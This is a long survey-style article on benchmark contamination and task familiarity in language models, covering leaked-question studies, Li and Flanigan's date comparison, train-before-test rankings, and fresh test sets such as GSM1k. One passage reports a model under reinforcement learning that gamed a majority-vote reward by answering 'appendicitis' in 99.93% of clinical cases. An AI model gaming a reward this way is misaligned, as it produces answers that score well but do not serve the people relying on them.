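The worked solutions probably matter less than one might expect, since the MATH copies included them too. Claude's longer explanations may be easier to learn from, but the experiments do not compare them with the MATH solutions. The form of the test also matters, since a slight improvement is easier to detect when a model chooses between two suspects than when it writes out a solution.

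In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) finetuned four models between these sizes, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions. They repeated the training four times for each model. Accuracy on the published wording rose by an average of 25 points compared with questions they had not leaked, and accuracy on paraphrases the models had never seen rose by 19. About three-quarters of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, although the 95% interval runs from half to all of it. Models of this size can already do some school arithmetic, so prior ability could explain the result, but so could the stage of training. Singh's LeakScale models also kept their gains when questions were reworded, but they only had to recall a short fact.

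Familiarity with a benchmark's wording can also spread, without any gain in skill. Opoku and Banahene finetuned two smaller models, of 360 and 500 million parameters, on half of a bank of 120 arithmetic problems. They then measured how much better each model did on the published wording of a problem than on new wordings of it. Finetuning increased this advantage by 2 points in the 360-million-parameter model. The increase was no larger for the problems it had trained on than for the other half. The researchers think the model had learned the style of the published questions. In the 500-million-parameter model, the increase was 4 points, but it varied too much between training runs to rule out chance.

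### Gains that reappear after post-training

The experiments above tested models soon after they had trained on the copies. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied what happens when a lot of other training follows. They continued pretraining four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. In one version of the data, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply, then fell back, ending about level with those of the clean models.

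The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training problems, using either finetuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to a problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. The contaminated models regained their lead, in most cases by 2 to 4 points, although this training included no test items. The copies had apparently affected the models in a way that did not show in their scores after pretraining.

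To see how far this advantage spread, Kocyigit and Yildirim used GSMPlus as the control for GSM8K, and HumanEval for MBPP. For the mathematics tests they calculated

d = (gain on GSM8K) − (gain on GSMPlus),

where each gain is the contaminated model's score minus the clean model's. A large d means that the advantage is mostly confined to the copied benchmark. After finetuning, the controls hardly gained, and d was larger for larger models. After GRPO, the controls gained too, though less than the copied benchmarks, and d was smaller for larger models. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turns leaked material into more general skill.

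The controls make this conclusion uncertain. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model might do better on it by remembering the originals, which would be a gain on near copies rather than on a separate benchmark. HumanEval is more independent but has only 164 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a gain of a few points could easily be chance. The study's error bars also leave out variation between training runs, and the trend with model size is based on two models from each of two families.

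## Were zero-shot and few-shot results earned on unfamiliar tasks?

GPT-3 attracted attention in 2020 because it seemed to learn tasks from its prompt. A user could give it three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", add a fourth with no label, and get the right label without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. If the model learns the task from the three examples, the same method should work for a task that nobody has written about. But if it has already trained on thousands of labelled reviews, the examples may only show it which familiar task the user wants.

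*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) describes few-shot prompting as a mixture of learning a task and recognising one from pretraining. It cites a 2022 finding by Sewon Min and colleagues that correctly pairing inputs with answers in the examples matters less than expected. A model that learned the task from the prompt alone should do much worse if those answers were wrong. Some familiarity with the test tasks may also be unavoidable. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), in-context learning can't work if the test tasks are totally unrelated to those in pretraining.

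### Li and Flanigan's comparison by date

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models from before 2024: five from the GPT-3 series and seven open models, including LLaMA and two finetuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. They used 16 classification datasets, released between 2009 and 2023, in which the model chooses a label for a text. This gave 192 model-dataset pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the collection of the model's training data ended, and in the other 56, it came out afterwards.

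Their yardstick was the majority baseline, the score of a program that always gives the most common label. In CREPE, a set of questions of which some rest on false assumptions, this program would be right 72.8% of the time, so a model with 70% has shown no skill. The result tables give these counts of pairs in which the model beat the baseline (ties don't count):

| Prompt | Dataset released before | Dataset released after |
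|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| Few-shot | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

Li and Flanigan found both differences significant at the 99% level, but their test treats the pairs as independent, and pairs that share a model or dataset are not. All seven zero-shot wins on later datasets came from GPT-3 models. Four of them were on FOMC, the central-bank dataset whose creators had tried it on GPT-3 before releasing it.

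They also asked each model to write training examples for each task, on the theory that a model that can do so has probably seen some. In 51 of the 56 later pairs, the model produced none, and it beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of those 51. But 31 of the 51 provide little evidence, because their models had no instruction tuning (finetuning on requests paired with good responses) and so couldn't follow a request for examples, whatever they had seen.

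### Some of the low scores are failures of format

The original GPT-3 model, davinci, scored 0.3% on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two possible labels, when the prompt contained no examples. Random guessing would score about 50%. With a few examples, davinci scored 91.7%, so it evidently could judge reviews, but without examples it didn't answer with one of the expected labels. The seven open models had similar trouble with two sets of political news from 2021, where their zero-shot scores ranged from 0% to 12.3%.

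Comparing a model with the majority baseline therefore tests both whether it can do the task and whether it answers in the expected form. Training on a few task examples could correct the form of its answers without making it better at the task.

Li and Flanigan found some evidence of this when they searched the finetuning data for Alpaca and Vicuna. They looked for phrases typical of each task and checked the matches by hand. In five cases they found more than one example of the task, and in all five the finetuned model did better than LLaMA on average. The table separates zero-shot from few-shot prompts.

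| Model | Task | Examples found | Zero-shot change | Few-shot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | SST-2, film reviews | 8 | +29.5 | −0.4 |
| Alpaca | NewsMet, metaphors in headlines | 4 | +15.9 | −1.4 |
| Vicuna | RTE, whether one text implies another | 33 | −2.5 | +23.8 |
| Vicuna | WNLI, the same with ambiguous pronouns | 33 | −2.8 | +18.3 |
| Vicuna | QNLI, whether a text answers a question | 28 | +7.5 | +12.6 |

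Alpaca improved only when the prompt had no examples. With examples in the prompt, LLaMA already scored 93.6% on the film reviews, so Alpaca's finetuning probably taught it how to answer rather than how to judge a review. On NewsMet, Alpaca remained below the majority baseline even after it improved.

Vicuna's gains look more like skill, since they are larger when the prompt already shows the format. However, its 33 examples for RTE and WNLI may be the same ones, because the researchers searched for both tasks with the word "entailment". The finetuned models improved in only 4 of the 18 cases where the researchers found no examples. That supports a link between exposure and score, but those four cases include the largest gain of all, 24.2 points for Alpaca on CREPE.

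### Spider and the trouble with correlations

For a task where the model has to write something, Li and Flanigan used Spider, a dataset of questions about databases with the matching queries in SQL, the standard database language. They first asked each model for the query without telling it the names of the tables or columns, and counted how often its answer matched the dataset exactly. They then supplied the names and measured how often the model's query returned the right result. Across the models, the two numbers rose together, with R = 0.88. (The caption of the chart gives R² = 0.88 instead, which would make R about 0.94.)

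For simple queries, an exact match is weaker evidence of contamination than Li and Flanigan suggest. They treat it as proof because the model could not otherwise know the names, but a competent programmer asked how many singers there are might guess that the table is called "singer" and write the same short query as the dataset. A more capable model would make more such guesses and also write better SQL, so general ability could produce the correlation without contamination. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they can't determine how much of the improvement contamination caused.

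Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, held the model constant instead. They wrote a new dataset, Termite, with 202 questions about 10 databases, and encrypted it to keep it out of search engines. GPT-3.5 did significantly worse on Termite than on Spider. To check that Termite was not just harder, they had ten people choose the right query from three options. Average accuracy was 94% on Termite and 91% on Spider. Choosing among three queries is easier than writing one, so with scores this close to 100%, the check might miss a difference in difficulty.

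Even if the two sets are equally hard, the drop is evidence about data contamination rather than task contamination. Both datasets test the same task, so training on text-to-SQL should help with both, and GPT-3.5's advantage on Spider would have to come from training on Spider's own data.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax law, also suggests that general ability does not fully explain such correlations. It estimates contamination at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1 on a set of tax cases. When the models answered directly, they scored 94.9% and 85.7%. When models instead translated each case into the logic language Prolog, the link between contamination and score was weak. Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had low contamination, scored 83.8%. General ability should help with both methods, so it may not explain why the link was weak in only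 one of them. But translation may limit how high any model can score, and the study tested too few models to settle the matter.

### Were the later datasets harder?

Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be hard for language models, such as GSM8K. They then compared each dataset's release year with the accuracy of models finetuned on it and found no correlation (R² = 0.001).

This check has two weaknesses. With only 16 datasets, the result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 in either direction. Accuracy after finetuning also measures how hard a task is for a model trained on it, which may differ from how hard it is for a model given only a prompt. Some new datasets are difficult in themselves. LIAR2, released in 2024, involves sorting news statements into six classes, and *DCR* (2025) reports that the best models reached only about 45% to 50% even after training on its test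 data. A low score on LIAR2 would therefore be poor evidence that a model did well on older datasets because it had seen them.

The design makes it hard to rule out differences in dataset difficulty, because most datasets are in the same group for every model. Nine count as earlier for all 12 models, and three count as later for all 12. Those three account for 36 of the 56 pairings of a model with a later dataset. Li and Flanigan had only three later datasets for each of the four newest open models, and four for each of the three newest GPT-3 models. A few unusually hard datasets could therefore account for much of the gap.

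Dataset release dates are also an imperfect measure of task contamination, because a new dataset can test an old task. NLI4Wills, from 2022, uses legal wills to test the old task of judging whether one text supports another. By Li and Flanigan's broad definition, a model trained on RTE would already be contaminated for NLI4Wills. Yet only one of the 12 models, LLaMA with examples in the prompt, beat the baseline on that dataset, and by only 1.2 points. If exposure to the task explains the high scores on older datasets, it apparently did not help these models much with a new dataset of the same kind.

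### Newer criticism of the method

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, argue that a difference between scores before and after the training cutoff can't establish contamination. They gave five leading models forecasting questions and kept only those resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have trained on an outcome. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions than on the later half, which is usually taken as a sign of leakage. This could happen without leakage if a model knows more about the period around its cutoff and its knowledge then becomes outdated.

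They also prove that more data of the same kind would not help. Before the cutoff, the observed error m is

m = m₀ − L,

where m₀ is the error the model would make with legitimate knowledge and L is the reduction due to leaked answers. Suppose the observed error is 0.15. The model may have had no leaked answers and an honest error of 0.15, or an honest error of 0.25 that leakage reduced by 0.10. Both would produce the same scores.

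Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to detect memorised answers. One is to look for a sudden change in performance at the training cutoff, since memorised answers stop at that date while other knowledge should change gradually. The other is to subtract the change in a second model that did not train on the answers. They combined the two on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points, each at the model's own cutoff. They found no significant drop at any other date they tried.

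Among newer models, they found one such jump in the forecasting questions. It occurred for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, with only 60 questions from before that date. A separate comparison of four leading models found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff, but it could have missed small effects.

Stale knowledge is a weaker objection to Li and Flanigan's result than to a forecasting test. Judging a film review requires little knowledge of recent events, and several of their datasets are a decade older than the models. A gap between old and new datasets can still have several causes, but the two remedies would be hard to apply because 16 datasets spread over 14 years are too few to locate a jump.

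Others question whether finding no gap rules out contamination. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs. The researchers also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the papers' abstracts. On these, scores usually fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for one group of models and by 0.7 to 2.3 for another. Similarly, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear decline on LiveCodeBench's original problems, but not on versions that a language model had rewritten while keeping the same solutions.

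To find out why, they took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the blanked-out abstracts but only 17.5% of the rewritten questions. The rewritten questions apparently did not trigger recall, even though the models had trained on the papers. Zhang and colleagues stress that the absence of a decline is not evidence that a test is uncontaminated.

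*InteractBench* (2026) found no sharp change by release year in the programming scores of models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) found no consistent advantage for research tasks published before the cutoff after controlling for difficulty, and *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference between puzzles from before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129). All three compare items by date, so they don't establish whether the models had been trained on these types of task.

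*CoreEval* (2025) is closer to Li and Flanigan's experiment because it uses older classification datasets. When the researchers updated the texts with recent information, zero-shot scores fell by 5.4% for closed models and 3.6% for open ones, with substantial falls in emotion and stance recognition. These falls are consistent with contamination of the original items, but the tasks stayed the same.

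### Instruction tuning made the exposure deliberate

An obvious alternative explanation for the rise of the GPT-3 series is that instruction tuning made the later models better at following prompts. Li and Flanigan reject it. They report that from davinci-001 to davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on newer ones, whereas a general improvement should have helped with both. Their result tables give a less tidy picture. Here are the average changes between the two models, in points:

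| Datasets | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Nine released before either model's data ended | +11.4 | +8.3 |
| Three released before only davinci-002's data ended | −10.6 | +11.9 |
| Four released after both models' data ended | −1.1 | +0.7 |

The few-shot results fit contamination well. Average scores rose on the datasets that davinci-002 could have been trained on and stayed level on the rest, although among the rest the score fell by 25.1 points on one dataset and rose by 28.9 on another. The zero-shot results do not fit contamination, because the largest average fall was on the three datasets that only the newer model could have been trained on, where contamination should have raised scores. The tables therefore do not rule out instruction tuning as an explanation.

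The two explanations also overlap, because instruction tuning often consists of task examples. In 2021, Google researchers built FLAN and the BigScience collaboration built T0 by deliberately finetuning models on dozens of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. To support a zero-shot claim, both teams left out whole groups of related tasks and tested the models on those. This is a better test of unfamiliarity than a release date, but it depends on how the researchers group the tasks, and pretraining may still have included examples of the tasks they left out.

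In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) tried to separate the effects of instruction tuning and task training. They studied Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B finetuned on about 4 million tables to predict missing values. Its developers had reported large zero-shot and few-shot gains over older methods. Gorla and Puduppully finetuned the same base model on the roughly 50,000 general instructions used for Alpaca, which include no tables, and it recovered 92.2% of Tabula-8B's performance on standard classification.

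The figure probably reflects Tabula-8B's weakness more than the benefit of instruction tuning. Tabula-8B's median advantage over the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, was 2.5 points on datasets with two classes and −0.3 points on those with more, so that baseline would probably also have recovered most of Tabula-8B's accuracy.

Tabula-8B did much better when the task was to predict which quarter of the range a number falls in, with a median advantage of 32.6 points. Gorla and Puduppully added 10,000 examples in the same format, from datasets they did not use for testing. This closed 71.3% of the gap between their model and Tabula-8B, and they attribute the rest to contaminated datasets. They also found, among Tabula-8B's best results, leakage that ordinary duplicate removal would miss. For example, a model trained on tables that pair dates with days of the week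 can fill in the day for a row that was not in its training data.

Zero-shot performance in the strict sense, on a kind of task the model never trained on, is now hard to claim for any common task. A model trained on a finetuning collection as large as Olmo 3's has probably seen examples of sentiment classification, judging whether one text implies another, and writing SQL. For such tasks, "zero-shot" can only mean that the prompt contains no examples.

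## Is training on the test task a fault, and can models still be compared?

Most models have now been trained on the common tasks, but some far more than others, which makes their scores hard to compare. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on the test task means using knowledge of an evaluation task in training, without using the test items themselves. Some developers do this openly. The teams behind Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining, and Stability AI rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta did it less directly, choosing the pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

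Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training on the test task is not malpractice, because predicting the next piece of web text is very different from answering questions, and developers are supposed to close that gap. They also doubt that anyone could reliably detect the practice or forbid it. But they find that it seriously distorts comparisons between models.

### Measuring the lead of newer models

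They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school mathematics. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention these training practices at about that time. Newer models might score higher simply because developers spent more computing power on them, so the researchers fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r.

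A is the model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and C is the pretraining compute in FLOPs (arithmetic operations). N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log C reaches cₑ, then rises at a rate set by α. The important number is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

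The researchers then finetuned every model on the same task data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public datasets. After this, newer and older models differed by half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Older models had gained much more from the finetuning, as expected if the newer ones had already received similar training.

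After finetuning, models with more pretraining compute still did better, and the formula explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. The researchers also reproduced the original gap by finetuning one copy of each larger pre-November model and leaving another unchanged. The finetuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and further finetuning of both groups removed the lead.

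The correction worked less well on some harder benchmarks, where the researchers reused the same finetuned models:

| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points | No |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 points | 0.2 points | No |
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | 1.5 points | 0.0 points | No |
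| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | No |
| MMLU Pro (ten answer options) | 3.6 points | 2.4 points | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 points | 1.3 points | Yes |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice data did not suit the last two benchmarks. Most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, for example, while those in MMLU Pro have ten. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap after finetuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. They offer a similar explanation for MATH but did not test it, so newer models may really be somewhat better at hard mathematics.

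The GSM8K result is also less precise than a gap of half a point suggests. In a second analysis, with a more flexible curve for compute, the researchers estimated the remaining lead at 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a true difference of up to about 6 points in either direction.

### Did the newer models know more?

The gap between newer and older models on MMLU seems to come mostly from the question format. Normally the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In a "cloze" test, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option whose text has the highest probability under the model. With cloze prompts, the gap was only 0.8 points and not significant. Newer models apparently had little more knowledge than older ones, but were better at answering multiple-choice questions.

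On two other benchmarks, switching from the cloze format to multiple choice widened the gap between newer and older models. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, and the two groups differed on them by 0.1 and 1.2 points. When the researchers rewrote the items as multiple-choice questions, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Finetuning all the models on the MMLU practice data reduced these gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

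This is good evidence that data contamination was not the main cause, because a model that had memorised the answers should usually do better in both formats. Memorising the items together with their answer letters would help only in the multiple-choice format, but it wouldn't explain why older models caught up after training on other questions.

GSM8K is harder to interpret because the study has no similar test that separates the format from the skill. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model mathematics as well as how to set out an answer. Older models eliminated the newer models' 19-point lead with a fairly small amount of extra training, but the newer models may still have been better at school mathematics before that training.

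### What a gap of 10 points, or of 1, can show

Suppose model A scores 70% on a test of 1,000 questions about contract law, and model B scores 60%. A law firm then finetunes both on the same 20,000 practice questions, after which A scores 74% and B scores 73%.

The 10-point gap is evidence that A currently answers more of these questions correctly. The gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is very unlikely to be luck. If the firm wants to use a model without further training, and the test resembles its work, it should choose A. But the gap is only weak evidence that A learned more law in pretraining or would lead on a different legal test, since A may just have had more practice with questions like these.

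If the firm plans to finetune, the 1-point gap is the relevant one. It is only half a standard error, so the firm might as well choose the cheaper model. The drop from 10 points to 1 suggests that most of A's lead came from something B could learn from the practice questions. That could be the answer format or the law itself, and we can't tell which from these scores. For someone who uses the models without finetuning, the 10-point gap still applies.

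The same reasoning applies to claims of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far newer models had raised the best score available for a given amount of pretraining compute. Giving every model the same finetuning made this improvement five to six times smaller. However, the study's main measure leaves out the cost of running a model. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar amounts of pretraining compute and had similar scores, but the newer model has about one-ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run, which is useful progress.

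### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform at the level of guessing and larger ones improve sharply, so that results from small models don't predict when the ability will appear. MMLU and GSM8K are two well-known examples. In the formula above, emergence occurs at the compute level given by cₑ. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues finetuned the pre-November models and measured how this level changed along the way. They also fitted a straight line between accuracy and the logarithm of compute. A higher R² means that the line fits better, so the improvement is less sudden. These are the MMLU results:

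| Practice examples | Compute at which scores start to rise | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 0.95 |

With 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about one twenty-third of the original compute, roughly the difference between Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 410M. The smaller models evidently encoded some of the knowledge that MMLU tests but couldn't use it to answer multiple-choice questions.

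This explanation competes with an earlier one, that emergence is an effect of the scoring. Accuracy doesn't rise when a model gives the right answer a higher probability but still ranks another answer first, so steady improvement can look sudden. Researchers who hold this view recommend measures such as the Brier score, which takes the probabilities into account. But on MMLU the improvement still looked sudden under the Brier score, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation there.

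For GSM8K, the compute at which improvement begins fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but this took 320,000 examples, and R² rose only to 0.86, so the improvement is still less regular than on MMLU. Emergence is also still real for people who use models without finetuning, since a small base model that guesses on MMLU can't usefully answer such questions. The result mainly weakens the claim that scale alone produces the ability, because a moderate amount of training on the task can produce it in much smaller models.

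### Do rankings agree after equal training?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned the correction into a general method, train-before-test, in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They finetuned each of 61 models separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 finetuned models, and then ranked the models on each benchmark.

They compared rankings using Kendall's τ. If P is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

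τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Without finetuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With equal finetuning, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55 before finetuning, compared with 0.84 afterwards.

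Finetuning might create this agreement artificially, so Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to have been in their training data. For base models, the ranking on this measure before finetuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after finetuning (τ = 0.78). Finetuning therefore seems to have revealed a difference that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51).

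Zhang and colleagues also found that a single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before finetuning and 86% after. This factor rose with pretraining compute. They conclude that it largely determines a model's potential, and that many of a model's apparent specialities may reflect the tasks it was trained on.

The choice of models and benchmarks probably makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model will outscore a 70-million-parameter one on almost any test. Agreement may be lower among models of similar size, which are the ones most buyers compare. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the researchers excluded six on which finetuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The results provide little evidence about long programming tasks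 or open-ended writing.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), however, reports that no reliable method yet predicts which pretrained model will do best after post-training. It focuses on open-ended tests such as HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions.

### Which training counts as equal?

Giving every model the same data is fair only if the choice of data doesn't determine the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, finetuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Many benchmarks, including the AIME, have no official training set.

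Wang and Heckel propose training on the test questions without their answers. The model is first trained on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answers each test question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards it for matching its most common answer. The first step can be essential. On a benchmark of clinical cases, a model that skipped it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time always earns the reward.

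In published results, several reasoning models finetuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led that base model by an average of 27 points. After the extra training used in this method, the base model nearly matched them. The versions that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its much stronger R1 model kept an advantage, so some finetuning apparently taught more than familiarity with the task.

Wang and Heckel attribute many of the gains that disappeared to familiarity rather than better reasoning. But their correction is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is also how developers made several of the finetuned versions, so the base model may have caught up by learning the same skill. As with GSM8K, closing the gap through training doesn't show what the model learned.

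By the definitions used here, training on the test questions without their answers is also data contamination. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half, and the scores were almost equal. This rules out a gain limited to the questions used in training, but the gain could still be limited to MATH500. Spiesberger and colleagues found such a benchmark-specific gain when they finetuned on half of MuSR.

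The amount of training also matters. *No Second Run* (2026) distinguishes a model's initial score from its learning aptitude, the points it gains for each tenfold increase in finetuning data, and finds that a model with a lower initial score can overtake one with a higher score. For example, if one model starts at 60% and gains 3 points per tenfold increase, and another starts at 55% and gains 8, both reach 63% with ten times the data, and the second leads with any more than that. A model's "potential" therefore has a single value only if the tester specifies how much training the model gets.

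### Closed models and ordinary users

These methods require finetuning access that outsiders often lack, because some companies don't let customers finetune their models easily, or at all. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this and hope the method will give them a reason to change. Until they do, outsiders can't apply the correction to those models, and the results from open models with at most 70 billion parameters may not carry over to them.

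Finetuning models before comparing them also takes much more computing time than testing them directly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 H100 GPU hours for finetuning and about 400 for testing. In Wang and Heckel's comparison on GSM8K, ordinary finetuning took 32 times as long as direct testing, and their own method took 6.6 times as long. Their method doesn't suit programming, where the most common answer is a poor guide to the correct one.

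Most users never finetune a model. For them, the ordinary score is closer to the performance they will get, and a model that could do very well after finetuning but answers poorly without it is the wrong choice. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting both kinds of score.

### Is a practised score still worth having?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend task training by comparing it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, so the organisers let everyone train that way rather than banning it. The runners' improvement at that altitude was real, and so is the competence of a model that has practised a task and then solves new examples of it. Developers also give models most of their useful skills by teaching them with examples.

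Some evidence suggests that the benefit can extend beyond the targeted test. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers selected pretraining documents that resembled the training examples of benchmarks. Models trained on this selection matched models trained on a strong public dataset, with less than half the compute. They still beat the models trained on the public dataset when the researchers selected documents to match one set of benchmarks and tested on another. Some of this gain may come from formats that the benchmarks share.

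The maintainers of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, saw more harm in the practice. They replaced its benchmarks in 2024, partly because some models might have trained on benchmark data or very similar data, and complained that some scores no longer reflected general performance on the task. The finding that rankings on different benchmarks agreed poorly before finetuning supports this concern. If a model had practised for one mathematics test, its score there was a poor guide to its ranking on another. Replacing the benchmarks did not solve the problem, because newer models also led on the new ones, and finetuning all models equally reduced that lead on every new benchmark that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried.

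The two sides mostly disagree about what a score is for. If a hospital tests models on the kind of clinical report it wants them to summarise, practice on such reports is an advantage, and the score measures what the hospital needs to know. But few people need a model to answer GSM8K questions. Researchers care about that score as a sign of general multi-step reasoning, and it becomes a weaker sign the more a developer trains on that kind of question. The altitude analogy has the same limit, since a race in Mexico City between runners with different preparation is a poor way to find out who is fastest at sea level.

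## Do scores hold up on fresh and altered versions of a test?

Outsiders often can't finetune closed models on the same practice data, but they can give any model a version of a test that wasn't in its training data and compare the score with the original. If contamination raised the original score, the new one should be lower. It can also be lower for other reasons, depending on how the two versions differ.

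One GSM8K question is about James, who writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week. It asks how many pages he writes in a year, and the answer is 624. A tester could replace it in several ways:

| Kind of replacement | Example | Reasons for a lower score besides contamination |
|---|---|---|
| New item of the same kind | Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24. At what price should he sell? | The new items are harder or contain errors |
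| Old item with new names or numbers | Maria writes a 4-page letter to each of 3 friends twice a week | The arithmetic is harder, or the new numbers don't make sense |
| Harder variant | James writes only once a week during the 8 weeks of summer | The question has an extra step |

Chance can lower the score in every case. If a model's true success rate is 80%, the difference between its scores on two 1,000-question tests has a standard error of 1.8 points. With two 30-question tests, it is about 10 points.

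A stable score doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. Opoku and Banahene found that gains from leaked questions can carry over to paraphrases.

### New school problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested 63 models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Scale AI, a company that produces data for AI developers, had people write the problems without using language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to produce a new one that needed a similar number of steps. The team discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

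The researchers then checked whether GSM8K and GSM1k were equally difficult. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. The researchers also tested two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K, but one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its scores are of little use for comparing difficulty.

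These are some of the results. The changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 | +0.5 |
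| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

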